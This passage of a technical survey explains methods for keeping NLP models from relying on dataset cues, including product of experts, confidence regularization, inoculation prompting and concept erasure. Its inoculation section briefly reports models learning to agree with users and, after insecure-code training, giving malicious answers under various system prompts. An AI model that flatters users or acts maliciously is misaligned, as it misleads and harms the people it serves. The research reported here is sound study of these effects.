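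The gap between BERT's two scores shrank only from 27.9 to 23.0 points, even though the strongest phrases hardly predicted the label any more. Part of the remaining gap may come from BERT answering from memory, and part from cues that a list of phrases doesn't capture. The weights also can't help with very rare phrases. If a phrase occurs in only one claim, 100% of its weighted occurrences have that claim's label, whatever the weight.

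### Weights from a cue-only model

A cue-only model can replace the phrase counts. It can learn any cue that a researcher can describe, including relations between the premise and the hypothesis. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) compared several ways of using such a model's predictions. In the formulas below, $b_j$ is the probability that the cue-only model gives to label $j$, $p_j$ is the main model's probability for the same label, and $y$ is the correct label.

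The simplest way is to weight each example by one minus the cue-only model's confidence in the correct label:

$$L=-(1-b_y)\log p_y .$$

If the cue-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example's weight is 0.1. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, strengthen the discount by raising the weight to a power $\gamma$, which they set to 2 by default:

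$$L=-(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y .$$

They call this the *debiased focal loss*, after an earlier loss that reduces the weight of examples the model itself already classifies well.

A *product of experts* leaves the weights alone and combines the two models' predictions during training. It multiplies their probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\log b),\qquad L=-\log\hat p_y .$$

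This loss updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time. The cue-only model already contributes whatever the cue can predict, so if the main model learned the cue as well, the loss would fall only slightly.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. If the cue-only model gives it 0.9, the combined probability is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1}=0.931 .$$

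The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has size $1-0.931=0.069$. If the cue-only model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the combined probability is 0.143 and the gradient is 0.857, about twelve times as large. The table compares this loss with the others, with the main model's probability for the correct label fixed at 0.6.

| Cue-only probability of the correct label | Ordinary loss | One minus confidence | Debiased focal loss ($\gamma=2$) | Product of experts |
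|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.857 |

Only the product of experts gives a larger gradient than the ordinary loss when the cue misleads. On an example where the cue-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 and the main model gives it 0.6, the gradient is about twice the ordinary one, and this ratio grows as the main model improves. Once the main model gives the correct label 0.95, the ordinary gradient is 0.05. Weighting by one minus the cue-only model's confidence reduces this to 0.045, while the product of experts raises it to 0.321, more than six times as much. The gradient stays large because the combined prediction still gives the correct label only 0.68, so the main model has to become even more certain to offset the cue.

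### When the cue-only model is sometimes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Write $x^b$ for the cue and $x^{-b}$ for everything else. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(y\mid x^b)}{p(y)} .$$

The cue-only model provides the fraction, except that Clark and colleagues leave out $p(y)$, which is the same for every label in MNLI. The main model then has to learn $p(y\mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything but the cue.

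They tested what happens with different kinds of cue by adding artificial tokens to MNLI's hypotheses:

- *Indicator*: the first token names the correct label 80% of the time.
- *Excluder*: the first token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels.
- *Dependent*: the first token is usually informative but sometimes random, and a second token at the end shows which. The cue-only model sees only the first token.

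The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network on test data in which the first token is random. In the last row, the first token was also random during training, which shows how well the network can do when there is no cue to learn.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| One minus confidence | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
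| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, without a cue | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Weighting by one minus confidence fails on the excluder, a token that rules out one of the three labels. The cue-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights are nearly all the same. The product of experts handles this cue well because it uses the probabilities of all three labels, including the one ruled out.

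The method does worse on the dependent cue. When the second token shows that the first is random, the main model can predict that the cue-only model will be misleading, so it learns to compensate by lowering its own probability for the label that the first token names. The cue-only model isn't used at test time, but the main model still lowers that probability, giving the label an average of 22.5% when it should give 33%.

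The *learned-mixin* method avoids this by letting the main model decide how much to trust the cue-only model on each input:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+g(x)\log b),\qquad g(x)=\log\!\left(1+e^{w\cdot h(x)}\right),$$

where $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector learned in training. On the dependent cue, $g$ goes to zero when the first token is random. The model then gives the named label 34.5%, almost exactly the right amount.

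But the main model can also lower the loss by learning the cue itself and setting $g$ to zero everywhere. This happened on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which models tend to pick answers from sentences that share many words with the question. On test passages with an added sentence of this kind, the learned-mixin model scored 42.3, no better than the 42.5 from ordinary training, with an average $g$ of 0.13. (These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers.)

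Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the entropy of the cue-only part,

$$R=\lambda\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big).$$

Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely, so the penalty keeps $g$ away from zero. The score rose to 51.8, while the score on ordinary SQuAD passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The strength of the penalty was tuned on the test set, so the gain is probably overstated. The cue-only model was also adapted to how the test's added sentences were written, and the score with a plainer cue-only model was 48.3. The product of experts, which has nothing to tune, reached 47.2 with the adapted cue-only model and lost only 2.0 points on ordinary passages.

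### Results on HANS and FEVER

For HANS, the cue-only model needs to capture word overlap. Clark and colleagues used a small linear classifier. Its inputs include the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise and whether the whole hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken sequence of words. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used similar features. Both groups trained BERT on MNLI.

| Experiment | Training | MNLI | HANS |
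|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| | One minus confidence | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| | Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% |

The simplest method does best in the first experiment. However, Clark and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suspect that the ensemble methods add to this instability, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better. In the second experiment, the debiased focal loss's lead over the product of experts is more reliable, because the standard deviations over four runs were only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Choosing $\gamma$ by its HANS score raised accuracy to 72.0%, but this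 again means tuning on the test set.

The methods in the table lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.3 points, and the tuned debiased focal loss lowered it by about 1.8, so they all give a net gain even if inputs like those in HANS are fairly rare. But the cue-only model was built with HANS in mind. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaced it with a model given only the hypothesis, accuracy on HANS fell slightly below that of ordinary training. The same change raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNLI's hard instances, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. With both cue-only models in the product, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the hard instances. A loss of this kind discounts only the cues that the cue-only model has learned.

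Improving a model on hard instances can also make it worse on easy ones. The debiased focal loss raised the accuracy of InferSent, an older and weaker network than BERT, from 68.9% to 73.1% on SNLI's hard instances, but lowered it from 84.2% to 73.5% on the whole test set. The gap between the two scores nearly closed, mostly because accuracy on the whole test set fell. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard instances and lost only 1.0 overall.

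On FEVER, with a claim-only model, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 56.5% to 66.3%, and the debiased focal loss raised it to 64.0%. These gains of 9.8 and 7.5 points are more than twice the 3.3 points from Schuster and colleagues' phrase weights. A claim-only model learns combinations of words as well as single phrases, which may explain the difference. The debiased focal loss lowered accuracy on the development set by 2.9 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a development score of 86.5% for the product of experts, half a point above ordinary training. A later paper by Sanh and colleagues, discussed below, copies this result as 84.5%, so the method may have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

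After training on SNLI, the product of experts also beat ordinary training by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten other datasets that don't share SNLI's cues. For this test, the researchers tuned the strength of the discount on each dataset's own development examples.

### Learning from the discounted examples

Clark and colleagues point out that discounting easy examples effectively makes the training set smaller. They suggest that an ideal method would keep these examples and force the model to solve them without the cue, since it could learn the intended reasoning from them too.

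*Confidence regularization*, from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps every example at full weight but asks for a less confident answer when the cue is strong. It first trains an ordinary model, the teacher, on the whole dataset. The main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities $t$ after a function $S$ has flattened them according to the cue-only model's confidence:

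$$L=-\sum_j S(t,b_y)_j\,\log p_j .$$

One way to flatten the teacher's probabilities is to raise each to the power $1-b_y$, where $b_y$ is the cue-only model's probability for the correct label, and rescale them to sum to 1. Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. If the cue-only model gives that label 0.1, the target is 0.93, but if it gives 0.9, the target falls to 0.57. The correct label has the higher probability in both cases, so the model still learns to choose it, but becoming very confident because of the cue increases the loss.

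Utama and colleagues report that confidence regularization gains 7 points on HANS with no loss of in-distribution accuracy. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other methods, using results from an earlier paper. On HANS, confidence regularization, weighting by one minus confidence and the product of experts all score between 67.7% and 68.6%. On MNLI, confidence regularization loses 0.6 points compared with ordinary training, while the other two lose 3.1 and 3.8.

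Confidence regularization, the gentler discount, is less effective when the cue is very strong. In the same comparison, models learned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and were tested on pairs that share most of their words. Ordinary BERT scored 33.5%, which is worse than guessing. Confidence regularization raised the score to 43.0%, and weighting by one minus confidence raised it to 57.4%. However, weighting lowered the score on ordinary question pairs by 5.8 points, while confidence regularization lowered it by 2.0.

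Li and colleagues' own method discounts words instead of whole examples. It finds the words that contribute most to a prediction, hides them, and adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the predictions with and without those words:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{hidden}},\,p_{\text{original}}\big).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two predictions are identical. Influential words are often the ones that carry the meaning, such as "excellent" in a film review. To protect them, the method trains a cue-only model on these words alone and is more likely to hide them in examples where that model is confident. It scored 68.6% on HANS with no drop on MNLI, but only 41.8% on the question pairs with shared words. The cue in those pairs is the overlap between the two sentences, and much of it remains after a few words are hidden.

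### Using a weak model when the cue is unknown

All of these methods need someone to identify the cue and build a model of it. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, avoid this by using a model too small to do much besides follow cues. Their weak model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million. They fine-tune it on the full inputs with the ordinary loss, freeze it, and then train BERT in a product of experts with it.

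In 43% of 1,000 MNLI training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. The weak model had learned two well-known cues without anyone specifying them. The remaining 14% may contain other cues.

The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on the two halves of HANS, averaged over six runs. Sanh and colleagues also tried adding the ordinary loss, weighted by 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss.

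| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, overlap gives the right answer | HANS, overlap gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product of experts and ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The product of experts raises accuracy by almost 30 points where overlap misleads and lowers it by 17 where overlap helps. The average over both halves rises from 62.4% to 68.8%, a gain similar to that from a cue-only model designed for HANS. Adding the ordinary loss gives nearly the same average, 67.9%, and recovers most of the accuracy lost on MNLI, but the model still gets most examples wrong where overlap misleads.

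On FEVER, discounting works better when the cue is specified in advance. The product of experts with TinyBERT raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 55.1% to 60.0% and lowered it on the development set from 85.6% to 82.0%. The gain is half of what Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got with a claim-only model, and it is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was 3.3 points. TinyBERT reads the evidence as well as the claim, so its predictions reflect the cues in the claims less precisely.

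The weak model can also be a large model that has seen little data, since models learn the most frequent cues first. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses BERT-base fine-tuned on only 2,000 random MNLI examples. According to Sanh and colleagues, a product of experts with this model got 55.2% on the half of HANS where overlap misleads and 80.7% on MNLI, close to their own results.

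*Just Train Twice* (2021) first trains an ordinary model, rather than a separate kind of weak model, with regularization that limits how closely it fits the data. It then collects the training examples that this model handles badly and gives them more weight when training a second model. If these examples are 5% of the data and each gets a weight of 20, they make up about half of the total loss. The first model must not memorize the training set, because it would then make no errors to learn from. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies this kind of overfitting as a way the method can fail.

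Methods that learn from a weak model's errors also give more weight to mislabelled examples, which adversarial filtering merely leaves in the data. If 2% of the training labels are wrong and nearly all of those examples are among the 5% that get a weight of 20, they account for about a fifth of the total loss.

### When the weak model is right for good reasons

These losses discount examples the weak model gets right, whether it relied on a cue or used the input as the task intends. Adversarial filtering doesn't distinguish between these cases either.

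Sanh and colleagues tested this by replacing TinyBERT with larger versions of BERT. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the half of HANS where overlap misleads, but 3% on the other half and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance for three labels. The main model still relied on overlap, but had learned to treat it as a sign that the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

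This can happen with a product of experts because a stronger weak model is right more often and more confident. Suppose there are two labels, and the weak model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 on most examples and 0.01 on a few, while the main model gives it 0.6 on all of them. The gradient is 0.007 on the first kind of example and 0.985 on the second, about 150 times as large. The main model then learns almost entirely from the weak model's mistakes, where the correct label is often the opposite of what a competent reader would usually guess.

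Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They first trained a fairly strong small model, then used their earlier methods with it. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the small model had learned valid ways of doing the task and the main model then avoided them.

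Their solution is to train the two models together, so that the large one can take over the complex patterns before the small one learns them. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{combined}}+0.2\,L_{\text{small}} .$$

Either model could learn a simple pattern, but if the small one learns it, both terms of the loss fall. The second term is small enough that it puts little pressure on the small model to learn anything more complex. To keep the two models from learning the same thing, the method also refits each one's final layer so that each model predicts the label as well as it can on its own. If both models then contained the same information, their combined prediction would count it twice and become overconfident, which would raise the loss.

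With a small model that ignores most of the word order, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI's hard instances and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but fell by one point on ordinary MNLI examples. With a hypothesis-only model trained in advance, accuracy reached 79.8% on the hard instances but fell by more than 7 points on ordinary ones. Training took about 1.3 times as long with BERT. The refitting step, which accounts for most of the method's complexity, added only 0.3 points on the hard instances and 0.2 on HANS.

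Joint training still requires a suitable small model. When Clark and colleagues used the same model in both roles, the results were often worse than with ordinary training. They also failed to get good results on MNLI when the small model reused the lower layers of BERT. How weak the small model should be depends on the task, and a researcher who doesn't know the cue has no challenge set for checking this. Accuracy below chance on ordinary data is an obvious warning, but a smaller drop could have other causes.

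The methods also stop working when the cue almost always predicts the correct label. Sanh and colleagues took 20,000 MNLI training examples and added a token to each that indicated the correct label with a chosen probability. When this probability was 60% or more, the product of experts was more accurate than ordinary training. But its accuracy still fell as the probability approached 100%, because the weak model was wrong on hardly any examples.

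### Accounting for the cue in the prompt

In October 2025, two groups published papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* on a method for language models that can follow instructions. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, fine-tune the model on the unchanged answers, and leave the instruction out at test time.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on a superficial cue. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using a training set in which reviews that mention the restaurant's ambiance are all rated 3 or 4 and the others are all rated 0, 1 or 2. Each review had tags listing its topics, which made the cue easy to find. They reversed this relationship between ambiance and rating in the test set. In one of their inoculation prompts, they told the model that "reviews with the ambiance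 category have higher sentiment than other reviews".

The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training with the cue. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by a warning at test time that ratings don't depend on the topic. Prompts that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the effect depends on describing the actual cue. The results are averages over at least ten runs. The method also worked when food was the cue and the reviews had no tags.

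The mechanism resembles a product of experts, in which a cue-only model already predicts what the cue can predict, so the main model gets little push to learn it. The instruction has a similar effect by making the model itself produce the cue-based answer. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, explain that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In one example, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

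Wichers and colleagues describe the mechanism with a simple formula. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning, $T_s$ how strongly it does so when given the instruction, and $T^*$ how strongly the training answers show it. After fine-tuning with the instruction and then removing it, they expect the level to be

$$T_{\text{after}}=T_0+k\,(T^*-T_s),$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the training answers follow the cue 100% of the time, and the original model follows it 10% of the time without the instruction and 80% with it. If $k$ is 1, the fine-tuned model follows the cue 30% of the time, instead of 100% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1.

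The formula also gives a way to choose the instruction before training, by picking the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. The correlation between this strength and the final accuracy was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings. The heuristic failed for a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, because none of the prompts brought out the behaviour.

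Inoculation differs from a product of experts in two ways. First, a frozen cue-only model makes the same predictions throughout training, whereas an inoculated model can gradually stop responding to the instruction as its parameters change. Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues on other behaviours suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Second, inoculation doesn't depend on examples where the cue fails. The restaurant data contained none, so only the instruction could distinguish the cue from the reviewer's opinion, and the model already knew enough about opinions to use the instruction. A model that couldn't already do the task would probably benefit less.

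An instruction can also discount the loss too much, as a weak model can when it is right for good reasons. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. The instruction kept the model from becoming playful, but also from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. When the answers were playful and brief and the instruction was to be brief, the model learned to be playful, as intended.

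Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. In another experiment, every user in the training data proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so the model learned to agree with users in general. Telling it to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this tendency, but "respond as if" was much less effective.

Inoculated models may also still show the unwanted behaviour under other prompts, which a test with only the standard prompt would miss. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues told models during this training that they were malicious, and afterwards the models showed far less of this behaviour in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found that the inoculated models still gave malicious answers under various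 system prompts, including a harmless one. In the restaurant experiment, repeating the statement about ambiance at test time made the inoculated model rely on the cue more than a model trained without inoculation did.

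## Removing the cue from the model's internal representation

Discounting a cue reduces the training incentive to learn it, but the model's internal representation may still contain it. This representation is the list of numbers that the network computes from a text before it picks an answer. If nothing in those numbers reveals the cue, the part of the model that picks the answer can't use it.

The oldest method for removing a cue from a model's internal representation is a kind of adversarial training. Researchers train the model against a second classifier, the *adversary*, which tries to predict the label using the cue. The term "adversarial training" more often means training on inputs altered to cause errors. For example, some of the methods that *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* (2021) reviews add small disturbances to the word embeddings, so that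 the model learns to give the same answer despite them.

### Gradient reversal

The technique comes from work on models that are trained on one kind of text, such as film reviews, and then used on another, such as book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained a network to classify texts while making it hard for a second classifier to tell which kind each text was. They used a *gradient reversal layer*, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014).

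In NLI, the adversary sees only the hypothesis. One training step works like this:

1. An encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate representations, $p$ and $h$.
2. The main classifier predicts the label from $p$ and $h$, and the adversary predicts it from $h$ alone.
3. Each classifier updates its own parameters to lower its own loss, so the adversary gets better at finding cues.
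4. The main classifier's gradient passes back to the encoder unchanged. The adversary's gradient first passes through the reversal layer, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$. (On the way forward, this layer does nothing.)
5. The encoder updates its parameters with both gradients, which helps the main classifier and hurts the adversary.

Suppose $h$ is a single number, 1 for contradictions and −1 for all other hypotheses, and the adversary gives "contradiction" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-h})$. For a contradiction, this probability is 0.73, and the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to $h$ is $0.73-1=-0.27$. Ordinary gradient descent would raise $h$ and make the contradiction easier to recognize. Flipping the gradient's sign lowers $h$ for contradictions and raises it for the other hypotheses, so the two groups move towards each other.

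Each update trains the encoder only against the current adversary. At $h=0$ the adversary does no better than chance, but the gradient is still −0.5, so the two groups can swap places until the adversary reverses its rule. A second problem, in a representation with 2,048 numbers, is that a linear adversary's gradient changes $h$ only along the few directions the adversary currently uses, and the same cue may be readable along others.

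If researchers have labelled the cue, the adversary can predict the cue instead of the answer. *Influence Tuning* (2021) trains BERT this way as a baseline. Researchers don't need cue labels if the adversary predicts the NLI label from the hypothesis. They only have to know that the hypothesis alone shouldn't determine that label.

### Two designs for NLI

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tried two designs on SNLI with InferSent, the older network mentioned earlier. The first adds an adversary $c_{\text{adv}}$ to the ordinary loss:

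$$L=L_{\text{NLI}}+\lambda_{\text{Loss}}\,L\big(c_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{GRL}(h)),\,y\big),$$

where GRL is the reversal layer, which also scales the gradient by a factor $\lambda_{\text{Enc}}$.

The second design has no separate adversary. It gives some of the hypotheses a random premise from another training example but keeps the old label $y$. The premise is now useless, so if the main classifier $c$ still predicts $y$, it must have used the hypothesis alone. The loss is

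$$L=(1-\lambda_{\text{Rand}})\,L_{\text{NLI}}+\lambda_{\text{Rand}}\,L\big(c([\mathrm{GRL}_0(p');\,\mathrm{GRL}(h)]),\,y\big),$$

where $p'$ is the representation of the random premise, $\lambda_{\text{Rand}}$ is the share of swapped pairs, and $\mathrm{GRL}_0$ blocks the gradient so that the premise encoder learns nothing from a mismatched pair. This assumes that the old label is wrong for the new pair. A neutral hypothesis often stays neutral when its premise changes, in which case the method penalizes a correct answer.

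| Training | SNLI test set | SNLI hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.22% | 68.02% |
| Adversarial classifier | 83.56% | 66.27% |
| Random premises | 78.30% | 55.60% |

A method that removed only the cue would lose accuracy on the easy instances and maintain or improve it on the hard ones. Both designs instead lost more accuracy on the hard instances than on the test set as a whole. (Adversarial training also did poorly on COPA.) One reason may be that Belinkov and colleagues reported the settings that did best on SNLI's validation set. That set contains the same cues as the training data, so choosing settings this way favours those that leave the cues usable.

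They also looked at ten words that appear mostly in contradictions, such as "sleeping" and "nobody". With one setting of the random-premise method, the model predicted contradiction 43% to 88% less often when a hypothesis contained one of these words. Belinkov and colleagues take this as a sign that the method removed some of the bias. But every hypothesis with "nobody" in their count was a contradiction, so predicting contradiction less often for those means more errors. With a stronger setting of the method, the model predicted contradiction more often for seven of the ten words.

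### Reading the cue from a frozen representation

At the end of training, the adversary did badly, as intended. Belinkov and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its hypothesis representations. This classifier did almost as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, which scores about 69% on SNLI. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary, but its representations still contained most of the cue. Researchers have since used similar probes on models debiased by other methods.

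A fresh classifier reached 63.26% accuracy even on the output of an encoder with random weights, compared with 34.28% for always choosing the most common label. The word embeddings carry much of the cue, and neither design updates them. Belinkov and colleagues suggest applying adversarial training to the embeddings too. At strong settings, the random-premise method lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy below 63%, but it also lowered accuracy on the task.

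Even with better embeddings, erasing a cue can remove information the model needs. One SNLI premise describes a man doing tricks on a skateboard, and its hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks". The model needs the word "nobody" to detect the contradiction, but that word is also the cue. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes the general point that if the information to keep is statistically entangled with the information to erase, no method can fully keep one and fully erase the other.

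### Many adversaries at once

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, reply that one adversary is too few for a representation as large as InferSent's. They train $n$ adversaries, each starting from different random parameters. The encoder and the main classifier minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{NLI}}-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{adv},i},$$

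while each adversary minimizes its own loss. Afterwards they freeze the encoder, train 20 fresh linear classifiers on the hypothesis representations, and report the best one. Lower accuracy means that less of the cue is left.

| Adversaries in training | Representation of 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 58% |
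| Ten | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 53% |

When the representation has 2,048 numbers, a single adversary removes very little of the cue, which agrees with Belinkov and colleagues' result. Twenty adversaries remove considerably more, though the remaining 53% accuracy is still far above the 34% from always choosing the most common label. In a smaller representation, one adversary accounts for most of the removal. Stacey and colleagues compared one and five adversaries again with ten random seeds and found a statistically significant difference at every size except 256. A large enough $\lambda$ also lets a single adversary remove more of the cue, but the model's accuracy on the task then collapses, which did not happen with 20 adversaries.

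These figures apply only to linear classifiers. After training the model against ten linear adversaries, the researchers trained a small nonlinear network on its 2,048-number representation. The network recovered the label 66% of the time, as often as a linear classifier does without adversarial training. Using nonlinear adversaries reduced this only to 62%. So the training had mostly rearranged the cue into a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Stacey and colleagues argue that this is enough if the model's own final classifier is linear, since it can't detect the cue either. Present-day language models apply many nonlinear layers to most of their internal representations, so the argument would cover only the last representation.

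The effect on accuracy was small. Averaged over ten runs, 20 adversaries raised accuracy on SNLI's hard instances by 1.6 points. One adversary raised it by 1.1 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, the product of experts raised accuracy by 4.2 points on the hard instances but lowered it by 3.9 on ordinary SNLI, while the 20 adversaries raised it by 1.7 on the hard instances and 0.8 on ordinary SNLI. Giving up a useful cue should lower ordinary accuracy, so the 0.8-point gain is a reason to doubt that the adversaries greatly reduced the model's reliance on the cue.

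Across SNLI and 12 other test sets, the 20 adversaries gained 2.5 points on average and the product of experts gained 1.2. Most of this came from two test sets on which the ordinary model scored only 38.4% and 30.4%. Without those two, the average gains are 0.6 points for the adversaries and 0.5 for the product of experts.

### Projecting out a direction

Instead of training an encoder against an adversary, one can look for the direction in the representation that carries the cue and delete it. If $v$ is that direction, as a vector of length 1, the simplest version is a projection,

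$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v .$$

All texts now have the value zero along $v$. How much this harms the task depends on the angle between $v$ and the direction $u$ that the model uses for the task. If the cosine of that angle is $c$, the projection shortens $u$ to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. At $c=0.3$, $u$ keeps 95% of its length, at $c=0.9$ it keeps 44%, and if the two directions coincide, it keeps none.

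*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies LEACE, a more refined method of this kind, to negation in BERT-base. LEACE finds the direction that best separates sentences with and without the concept, then projects it out. Doing this at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one test task from 59% to 45.7%, so BERT was evidently using the direction. But erasure brought pairs of nearly identical sentences only about 10% closer together even at layer 11, where it had the largest effect, so most of what distinguished them lay outside the deleted direction.

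*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled tests, existing erasure methods either left much of the concept readable or destroyed all the useful information. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, tries to limit the damage by keeping the changed representations similar to those of natural texts. None of this work shows that a model reasons as intended after a concept has been erased.

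*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) searches the model's representation for directions that stand for an unwanted concept, then projects them out throughout fine-tuning. The model can't lower its loss through those directions, so it has to fit the data some other way. After training, the model runs without the projection. The method doesn't need training examples on which the cue fails, but someone has to recognize the cue among the directions found. The model can still learn the cue if it is also readable elsewhere in the representation. If the task needs the same direction as the cue, the projection blocks the task's use of it too.

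### Pushing the cue and the task apart

A gentler alternative leaves the cue in the representation and tries to keep it separate from the task. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains two linear classifiers, or *probes*, on a model's hidden layers. One predicts the label and the other predicts the cue. Their weight vectors, $w_c$ for the label and $w_s$ for the cue, give two directions, and the overlap between them is

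$$\mathrm{CDRE}=\left|\frac{w_c\cdot w_s}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}\right| .$$

During fine-tuning, Singh penalizes the correlation between the two directions in the last layer, with a weight of 0.1, and recomputes the directions every ten steps. This correlation is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

The method requires a small set of examples labeled for both the answer and the cue. The cue must not predict the answer in this set, because otherwise the label probe would learn the cue.

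Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three tasks, each with a cue that agreed with the label in 99% of the training examples. Two tasks used film reviews, with capital letters marking negative reviews in one and a prefix naming a different speaker for each class in the other. The third task was a two-label version of MNLI, with word overlap as the cue. The table gives accuracy on test data where the cue is absent or uninformative.

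| Cue | Model | Ordinary | With penalty | *Just Train Twice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

*Just Train Twice* relies on errors from a first round of training, and some of these tests produced few. In the test with capital letters, Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong after that round.

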